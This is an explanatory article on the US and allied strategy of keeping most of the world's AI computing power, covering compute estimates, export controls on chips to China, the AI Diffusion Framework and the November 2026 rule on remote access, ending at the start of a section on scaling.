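# The US and Allied Strategy of Holding Most of the World's AI Computing Power, and the Case Against It

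## Computing power and how a national lead in it is counted

Compute, short for computing power, is the capacity of specialized chips in data centers to create and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments have treated it as a strategic resource since at least 2022, when the United States first banned sales of its best AI chips to China. One influential view is that the United States and its allies should own or control more compute than everyone else, especially China, and keep that lead.

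Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is a prominent supporter of the strategy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of US technology policy from December 2026, places it alongside Washington's "tech hawks". It puts Jensen Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, on the opposite side. Huang argued that tighter limits on chip sales would only speed up China's own chip industry. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells the chips.

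Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the American stock of AI computing power at three to ten times China's. Real changes explain only part of that range, and the rest comes from differences in what analysts chose to count.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's request into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters, billions of times. An ordinary processor does this arithmetic a few steps at a time, while an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once. The main families of AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. These chips need a fast supply of numbers to multiply, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. They also wire thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single job.

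Training creates or improves a model. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. Unlike a training run, it continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost grows with the number of users.

Training AI models and serving them to users make different demands on a country's stock of chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That is a lot for one company but very little for a large country. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary urging Washington to protect its compute advantage, compares this to manufacturing. A country with few production lines can still build one excellent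 product, but it can't build many of them or sell them to everyone. So a strong Chinese model is not evidence that China has much compute, and a large American stock of compute does not rule out a Chinese model of equal quality.

### Who holds which part of the supply chain

Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, mostly for their own data centers. AMD sells a competing line, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a small but growing share. Google's position has been improving quickly. Broadcom, the American firm that produces Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress,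 is the source of a large share of the published numbers on compute.

The American designers mostly do not manufacture these chips. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip and does the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats TSMC's most advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging, and high-bandwidth memory as critical inputs. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron is the American supplier. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that make the most advanced chips economical to make.

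China has a company at most of these stages: Huawei for design, SMIC for fabrication, and CXMT for memory. It has no equivalent of ASML, and export controls, which require sellers to get a government license, keep ASML's EUV machines out of the country. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes SMIC's process as well behind TSMC's, with more defective chips and worse performance. RAND reports that Huawei also used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC. These gave China as much computing power as roughly 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

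Data centers are the last stage, and the United States itself dominates it. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the country, more than ten times as many as in any other, though the number of buildings is a poor guide to the number of AI chips inside them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

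Chip production became the binding limit on the buildout in 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). New factories take years to build, so money alone can no longer speed up the buildout much. While this limit lasts, chips that go to one country leave fewer for others.

### Location, ownership and access

A country's computing power can be counted by where the chips are, who owns them or who has access to them. If an American cloud company builds a data center in Malaysia, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents them over the internet to a Chinese AI developer, that computing power is correctly described as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by access.

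Ownership is the easiest to estimate, because chip vendors report their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it counts rented compute as belonging to the company that owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore own very little in this dataset, although they are among the heaviest users. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate dataset, which Epoch AI added in September 2026, that estimates how much compute five of the leading developers use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute is probably not used by frontier labs. A good part of it runs advertising, recommendation systems and other companies' products.

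The distinction between owning computing power and having access to it matters more for China, because Chinese firms probably keep most of the chips they own inside China but can also rent computing power abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, came under US investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and in November 2026 the US government issued a rule to block such rentals.

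Rhodium Group divides the installed base in the United States (all the AI chips in working use there) by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever the chips are. It estimates a ratio of about 6 to 1 for 2027, which would rise to 12 to 1 if Washington shut off rental and smuggling and withdrew export licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip. Assuming the American stock is the same in both cases, about half of what Chinese firms could use in 2027 would reach them through those three channels, so an estimate that leaves them out could easily be off by a factor of two.

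Sales figures also count chips before they are in use. Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes of its own sales figures that weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data center. Totals quoted as installed compute are often totals of delivered compute, and the difference matters in a fast-growing market.

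### The main estimates

The estimates used most often in the debate come from groups with different aims. AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement, but wants stricter enforcement of chip sanctions if there is to be a race with China. The CSIS paper argues that national totals are the wrong measure, but it also gives one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States has room to slow its frontier research, which is easier to argue the larger the US lead is. Epoch AI has published two estimates of how computing power is divided among countries. The first, from May 2025, adds up the performance of known GPU clusters. The second, from October 2026, uses customs records and appears on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page.

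| Estimate | Refers to | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Advanced chips suitable for AI | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| RAND | Spring 2025 | Total compute, no method given | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | about 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| CSIS | End of 2025, projected | Number of chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
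| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to 2026 | Performance of chips, by country of arrival | 72% | about 10% | 7.2 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | Compute | not given | not given | about 9 |

RAND's chart gives the United States 77% of computing power and China 12%, so the United States has 6.4 times as much as China (77 divided by 12) and 3.3 times as much as the rest of the world combined (77 divided by 23). The same commentary also includes the figure "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China", which the chart does not support, because China's share would have to be 7.7% for a ratio of ten. Where the tenfold figure appears elsewhere, it may come from this commentary.

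The customs figures are now the most useful, and the others are mostly of historical interest. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records show where they go next. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Taipei that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, against 72% for the whole period since 2022. The gap with China was still widening then. Epoch AI's 10% figure for China includes chips that China makes itself.

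### Why the estimates differ

CSIS has the lowest ratio because it counted chips, which differ greatly in power. Its Chinese total is about 2.7 million Nvidia chips weakened to satisfy US rules, such as the H800 and H20, plus 1.9 million Huawei processors. The American total of 14.3 million includes Nvidia's best chips. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

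Most analysts now correct for differences in chip performance by converting chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

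何 reports from Epoch AI data that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by performance, which makes the average chip in China about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The CSIS projection of 3.1 to 1 looks like an outlier, but adjusting it for this difference raises it to roughly 6 to 1, which is close to RAND's chart and not far from Epoch AI's 7.2.

Counting by electric power gives yet another figure. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% in gigawatts. I expect a count by power to overstate the computing power of whichever side has the less efficient chips.

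 Huawei's chips generally need more electricity for the same work.

Comparisons of national computing power can be badly wrong when they mix units. CSIS compared China's official 2025 target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity with 8,840 exaflops for the five biggest American labs, and found a thirtyfold gap. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) But the Chinese target refers to 32-bit arithmetic, according to Hanso (2025), a paper for the Estonian think tank ICDS. CSIS credited each H100 chip with 4 petaflops, a speed it reaches only on 8-bit numbers. The chip is about sixty times slower on 32-bit numbers, which reduces the American figure to about 150 exaflops, half the Chinese target. Both versions of the comparison are best ignored, because the Chinese target does not measure AI chips.

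Smuggled chips are the largest known omission. CSIS left them out because it could not quantify them, and Epoch AI's ownership data also exclude them. In 2025 RAND wrote that even the highest estimates of smuggling typically involved tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is far higher, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI based this estimate on cases of chips diverted on their way to a buyer and signs of resale inside China, and warns that the same chips may appear in both.

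A rough calculation shows how much hangs on this. If 660,000 is a third of the Chinese total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 1.3 million arrived legally or came from domestic production. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate gave the United States about 75%, or 12.8 million. The ratio is then:

- 9.7 to 1 without smuggled chips
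- 6.5 to 1 with the median estimate
- 4.4 to 1 at the top of the smuggling range

The inputs may not all be from the same date, so the decimals are not reliable. But ignoring smuggling would produce about the difference between "six to one" and "nine to one". Customs data should capture some of the smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

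Epoch AI's older percentages come from a cluster dataset that covers only about 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, according to *US vs China*, a website that republishes the data. In March 2025 the dataset held 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7. Two months later the published shares implied a ratio of 5. With a sample this small, the ratio can swing when a few large clusters are added or removed. Coverage is also uneven because Chinese operators disclose less, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the dataset in its own study, advises treating the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. AI Futures Project cites a survey of over 500 AI supercomputers to support its 75/15/10 split between the United States, China and the rest of the world. That survey is probably the same dataset, in which case the two estimates do not confirm each other.

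### What "more than the rest of the world" can mean

The simplest definition of a national lead is holding more than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the policy debate instead uses the ratio to China's computing power alone. Neither measure shows how much compute a single project can use. CSIS argues that this amount decides the contest, because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one of its labs to match the American leaders.

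In theory, China could greatly reduce the American lead by concentrating its compute in one project. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled two-thirds of its 15% in a national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. The American company would lead by 1.5 to 2 times, compared with the fivefold lead between the countries. Parrack, without assuming any pooling, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio of nine to one.

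The physical evidence so far points the other way. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers in July 2026. CSIS had judged that China could likely already build clusters of 100,000 GPUs. Horinger may well have that many chips, since each Ascend does less than an H100, but the largest American sites are now much bigger. However, China may have sites that outsiders haven't identified, and developers can sometimes spread one training run over several data centers.

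A lead can also be stated as the number of years China would need to reach the stock the United States has today. If China's stock multiplies by *g* each year and the American stock is *R* times as large, that number is ln *R* / ln *g*. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that total world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that new capacity sold per quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow to the same rate.

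| Ratio today | Lead if China grows 3.3-fold a year | Lead if China grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 to 1 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 9 to 1 | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

Parrack calls this a "multiyear lead on compute". It amounts to about two years if China keeps pace with the world's growth. Because computing power is growing so fast, a large ratio translates into fewer years than one might think. For the same reason, the difference between seven to one and nine to one, which takes up much of the argument over numbers, changes the lead by only a couple of months.

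Read plainly, the aim is to hold more than half of the world's AI computing power, and the United States has already met it without its allies. It has 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, about 2.6 times as much as all other countries together, and even an error of 20 percentage points would leave it above half. Allies can add little to that share, because only about 18% went to countries other than the United States and China, but they matter for production. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the world's capacity is less than a year old, so a country that stopped receiving new chips would lose most of its share within a year or two. TSMC makes nearly all of those chips in Taiwan, using Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory.

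## How the United States and its allies build and protect the lead

Until 2022, US officials applied a "sliding scale", under which China could buy advanced technology as long as American firms stayed a couple of generations ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach in September 2022. He said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, including the best processors and memory (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

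Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises whenever American technology improves, so the gap stays about the same. Under a fixed limit, the gap grows with every new generation of chips.

Sullivan was talking about chip quality. Later rules dealt with how many chips a country may have, and then with who may use them over the internet. Officials have also not always sought a lead "as large as possible". The Trump administration still aims for American superiority, but since January 2026 its rules have allowed some sales that Sullivan's standard would rule out.

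| Date | Main change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License needed to send China the best AI chips and the tools to make them | In force, with amendments |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, more countries, and Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world | In force, with amendments |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | In force |
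| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework: worldwide licensing, with limits on how much compute goes where | Never enforced, formally rescinded |
| January 2026 | Nvidia's H200 and similar chips may go to China case by case | In force |
| November 2026 | License needed for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms | In force since November 19 |

### Denying China chips and tools

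The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first controls on October 7, 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later, lists their main targets as advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making chips. Commerce gave military reasons for the controls. It expected China's armed forces and intelligence services to use AI for weapons design, faster decisions and surveillance, and it thought even small numbers of chips could help them.

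TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. The Commerce Department covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American licensing to a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses some of these, so a shipment from Taiwan to China can need an American license.

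To decide which chips need a license, Commerce uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. (CSIS's figure of 4 petaflops for the same chip is twice as high because it relies on a shortcut that skips zeros, which TPP ignores.) Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above that threshold at 4,992, while the B200, from 2024, scores about 36,000. The threshold has stayed at 4,800 even as the best chips have far exceeded it, as Sullivan's approach implies.

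The 2022 rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling them as the A800 and H800, with processors as fast as before. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density test stops a designer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia then made the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under a second threshold of 2,400.

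Before the October 2023 revision, whether a sale needed a license depended mainly on where the chips were going. The revision extended the requirement to sales to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, now needed a license to buy the chips. In the terms used for counting compute, Commerce now controlled ownership as well as location, but it still did not control access.

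In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted more of what China would need to make its own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, on more tools for printing, etching and coating silicon, and on software that makes such tools more capable. Cutting off chips reduces China's stock almost at once, since most of any country's compute is less than a year old. Tool controls matter more later, because they limit how many replacements SMIC and CXMT can produce.

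### The H200 exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly brought back the sliding scale. Before January 15, 2026, Commerce applied a presumption of denial to any application to export a chip of this class to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 easily qualifies for this review. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and Commerce may well have set the TPP limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

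An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for users in the United States
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorized remote users

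An independent American laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export, although it may test a sample from each batch. The first two conditions respond to the chip shortage, since each H200 sold to China could otherwise leave an American data center with one fewer chip.

The volume cap is a limited safeguard. For each product, it allows China one chip for every two that American customers have received. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s within the United States, China could receive up to 500,000. The H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 (its advantage is in memory), so these chips would add 500,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese stock of roughly 2 million at the end of 2025. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall by a fifth, from 6.5 to about 5.2. Actual sales could be far lower, since Commerce can refuse any license application and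 Beijing can discourage Chinese firms from buying.

The Trump administration presents the exception as compatible with American superiority. This is true of chip quality, because American firms can buy better chips than the H200. But the exception could still shrink the American lead in total compute, which gives anyone who wants to protect that lead a reason to oppose it.

### Building at home

Denial only limits China's computing power. To increase America's, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022, with $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. Sullivan said this was more than the Manhattan Project cost in real terms. The money was meant to attract private investment rather than replace it. Recipients accepted limits on new investments in China.

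The stated goal of the CHIPS Act was to make the United States less dependent on foreign chips. Four years later, the country has a dominant share of the world's data centers but still depends on Taiwan for the chips inside them. The Act is not the main reason for this lead, since private companies paid for most of the data centers because they expected customers.

The law was meant to address a different weakness, US dependence on chips made in Taiwan. Domestic chip factories would at least partly protect the United States from an interruption in production there, which a lead in installed compute does not do.

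### Placing compute with allies

American companies also build data centers abroad, and the government has reasons to let them. The Commerce Department concluded in 2025 that US developers of advanced models might need large clusters outside the United States to keep their lead. Foreign customers also want computing power, and if they can't get it from American firms, they may eventually turn to Huawei. But chips abroad are easier to steal, divert or rent to a Chinese company.

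The United Arab Emirates was an early test, since it needed licenses for advanced chips after the 2023 revision. Washington used those licenses as leverage over G42, the largest Emirati AI company. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner in return for access to Nvidia chips. US officials liked the result but did not want to repeat months of talks with every country that wanted a data center.

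In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the closest any government has come to writing a national compute lead into law. The framework required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer.

Companies from the United States and 18 of its closest allies could buy chips almost freely for use within the group. The allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Several of them hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain, including ASML's lithography machines and South Korea's memory chips.

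Most countries were in the **middle tier**, including India, Poland and the Gulf states. Each could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Small orders needed only a notification. A local company that accepted security checks could become a "validated end user" and receive more chips, which would not count toward the country's total.

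**Adversaries.** For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, the framework changed almost nothing, since they were already cut off.

The limits that matter most here applied to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A US company with "universal" validated status could build in most middle-tier countries without asking each time, on three conditions:

- at least 50% of its total computing power stayed in the United States
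- no more than 25% was outside the United States and the 18 allies
- no more than 7% was in any one middle-tier country

An American company with a million chips, for example, would have to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as India or Brazil, so using the full 250,000 would require at least four countries. The remaining 250,000 could go to Japan, France or any other close ally, or stay in the United States.

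The percentages applied to each company separately, so they did not directly set a national share of the world total. The five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By a rough calculation, if all five had placed as much of it abroad as the rules allowed, they would still have had 35.5% of the world total in the United States, and at least 53% in the United States and the 18 allied territories combined. The limits on these five companies alone would therefore have kept more than half of the world's compute in the United States and its closest partners.

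About 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, so American companies were on average already well above the 50% floor. The floors would have guarded against a future rush to build abroad, where land, power or subsidies might be easier to get. Carnegie made a similar point in January 2025, adding that the framework would make sense only if Washington also eased the building of data centers and power plants at home.

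The country caps would have become a constraint sooner. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, and the cap of 50,000 H100s is about 4% of that. A middle-tier government with serious AI ambitions would have had to bring in a validated company or negotiate with Washington.

The framework also extended export controls to the parameters of the most capable closed models, above a threshold that no model had yet reached, but exempted openly published models. Allied buyers had to certify that they would not rent firms from outside the group enough computing power to train a model above that threshold. This requirement would have dealt with at least part of the problem that Commerce returned to in November 2026.

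### Why the framework was dropped

The chip sellers opposed the rule from the start. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hardest, and Oracle called it the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. The limits would have reduced their sales and disrupted plans for foreign data centers. They also argued that countries facing American caps and paperwork would buy from Huawei instead, and that China would end up with most of the world market.

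Biden officials had considered this and thought it was wrong for the time being. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its advanced AI chips, and Chinese firms were still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for their own use. A country that can't meet its own demand is unlikely to export much. I think the officials were right about 2025, but their argument gets weaker every year that Chinese production grows.

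 The framework's supporters included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who competes with Chinese developers, and the House of Representatives' committee on China.

Partner governments also opposed the framework, including many NATO members in the middle tier. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Commerce promised a replacement, but no general limit on the location of American compute has replaced the framework. For 18 months after the announcement, companies did not know which parts of the old system still applied.

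### How controlled compute reached Chinese firms

Chinese developers have obtained restricted computing power by smuggling chips into China and by renting chips in other countries. Renting was mostly legal because of how the US Commerce Department had interpreted its own rules.

In 2009 the Commerce Department issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation, while the chips and any controlled software stay where they are. This was reasonable when cloud computing was a minor business. By the 2020s, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips and would almost certainly not get one. But a Malaysian-owned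 data center could buy the same chips and, under the 2009 opinion, rent them to that subsidiary indefinitely.

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, is suspected of involvement in both channels. It rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips into China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed.

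Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control office. Commerce also waited months to put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign firms subject to special license requirements, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, after the scandal had broken. If these reports are accurate, the main obstacle in this case was a decision not to enforce existing rules, which a stricter rule would not have fixed.

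It is uncertain how much computing power China gets from smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of China's compute to smuggling, and that share doesn't include rented chips, which never enter the country. Both channels meet demand that Chinese factories can't, so closing one probably pushes some buyers toward the other.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, Commerce released the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed Commerce to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This arrangement is unusual and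 fits reports that other departments had lost patience with Commerce.

Commerce restricted chip shipments based on who will use the chips, but did not declare rental itself to be an export. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data center abroad now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The same applies if the chips are already abroad and their owner starts to serve such customers.

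The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s (four or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). This is very little for a frontier developer. If GPT-4's 25,000 GPUs were A100s, as is widely believed, they totaled about 125 million TPP, ten times the threshold. The same training run would take ten times as long on the permitted amount, and current frontier models need far more computation than GPT-4 did.

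**Linked data centers.** An operator might try to stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Commerce adds up the computing power of sites that are networked to work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster. Small sites that aren't linked this way still seem to fall below the limit. They would be of little use for training a large model, but a Chinese company could run trained models on them, since each user's request needs only a few chips.

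The parent-company test depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. The test covers every country under a US arms embargo, as well as Macau. Data center operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers, which can be difficult when the owners are shell companies.

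Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license for all advanced AI chips, whoever the final customer is, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license. This favors American ownership of compute in these countries, which was also one of the Diffusion Framework's goals. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

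The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show this when the designer is from a restricted country. These requirements are aimed at cases like Huawei's use of a proxy company to buy from TSMC.

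Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Commerce has limited leverage over them because they already have the chips. Its main threat is to refuse future shipments, which is serious for a growing cloud company but less so for one that plans to leave the business.

The rule has two large loopholes. First, Commerce will review applications case by case, without presuming denial, so an administration that wants a trade deal with Beijing could approve many of them without changing the rule. Second, companies may still rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a user sees. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models, and it could use the same chips for both. A data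 center operator could tell the difference only by monitoring what its customers run, which customers have good reasons not to allow.

Members of Congress want a firmer legal basis. Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access itself has passed the House, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the new rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures a day after the release.

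### How much the rule could add to the lead

If the United States has *R* times as much compute as China, and Chinese firms lose a fraction *f* of what they can use, the ratio becomes *R* / (1 − *f*). For example, if the ratio starts at nine to one and Chinese firms lose the quarter of their compute that they rent, it rises to 9 / 0.75, or twelve to one.

After losing a quarter of its compute, China needs three to four months to recover at the growth rates used for the national lead, which are between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year. It has to multiply its remaining compute by 1.33 to get back to where it was.

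| Share of compute that Chinese firms lose | From 7.2 to 1 | From 9 to 1 | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 9.6 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 3 to 4 months |
| One half | 14.4 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 7 to 9 months |

The second row matches the doubling in Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario. The November rule can't cause that doubling alone, because the scenario also assumes an end to smuggling and to H200 licenses.

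Ending the rentals would raise the ratio from nine to one to twelve to one only if the original estimate included rented chips. If it included only chips inside China, Chinese firms really had a third more compute than the estimate suggested, and the gap in usable compute was 6.75 to one. Ending the rentals would then bring the ratio back to nine to one. The gain in time is the same in both cases.

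The estimated recovery times could be too short because they assume that China's remaining compute keeps growing as fast as before. If renting was the easiest way for Chinese firms to get new chips, losing it would also slow their compute growth, and the gap would keep widening.

The rented chips are mostly in Southeast Asian data centers, whose owners will look for other customers. Even if American developers rented all of them, the ratio would rise only from 12 to about 12.3, because the American stock is already so large.

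Licenses to sell H200s to China work against the remote-access rule. China had an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a quarter of that is 500,000. The volume cap would allow the same number if American customers had received a million H200s. In that case, Commerce could cancel the remote-access rule's entire gain by approving sales under the rule it issued ten months earlier.

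## How more computing power turns into better AI and faster research

Supporters of the compute lead expect three benefits from it. A developer with more chips can train larger models, do more experiments to find better methods, and run more copies of a finished model. With nine times the compute, a developer can run about nine times as many AI workers, but its research probably goes only about three times as fast. So far the lead has put American models only months ahead of Chinese ones.

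### Larger training runs

AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, attributes most past gains in AI capability to using more compute.

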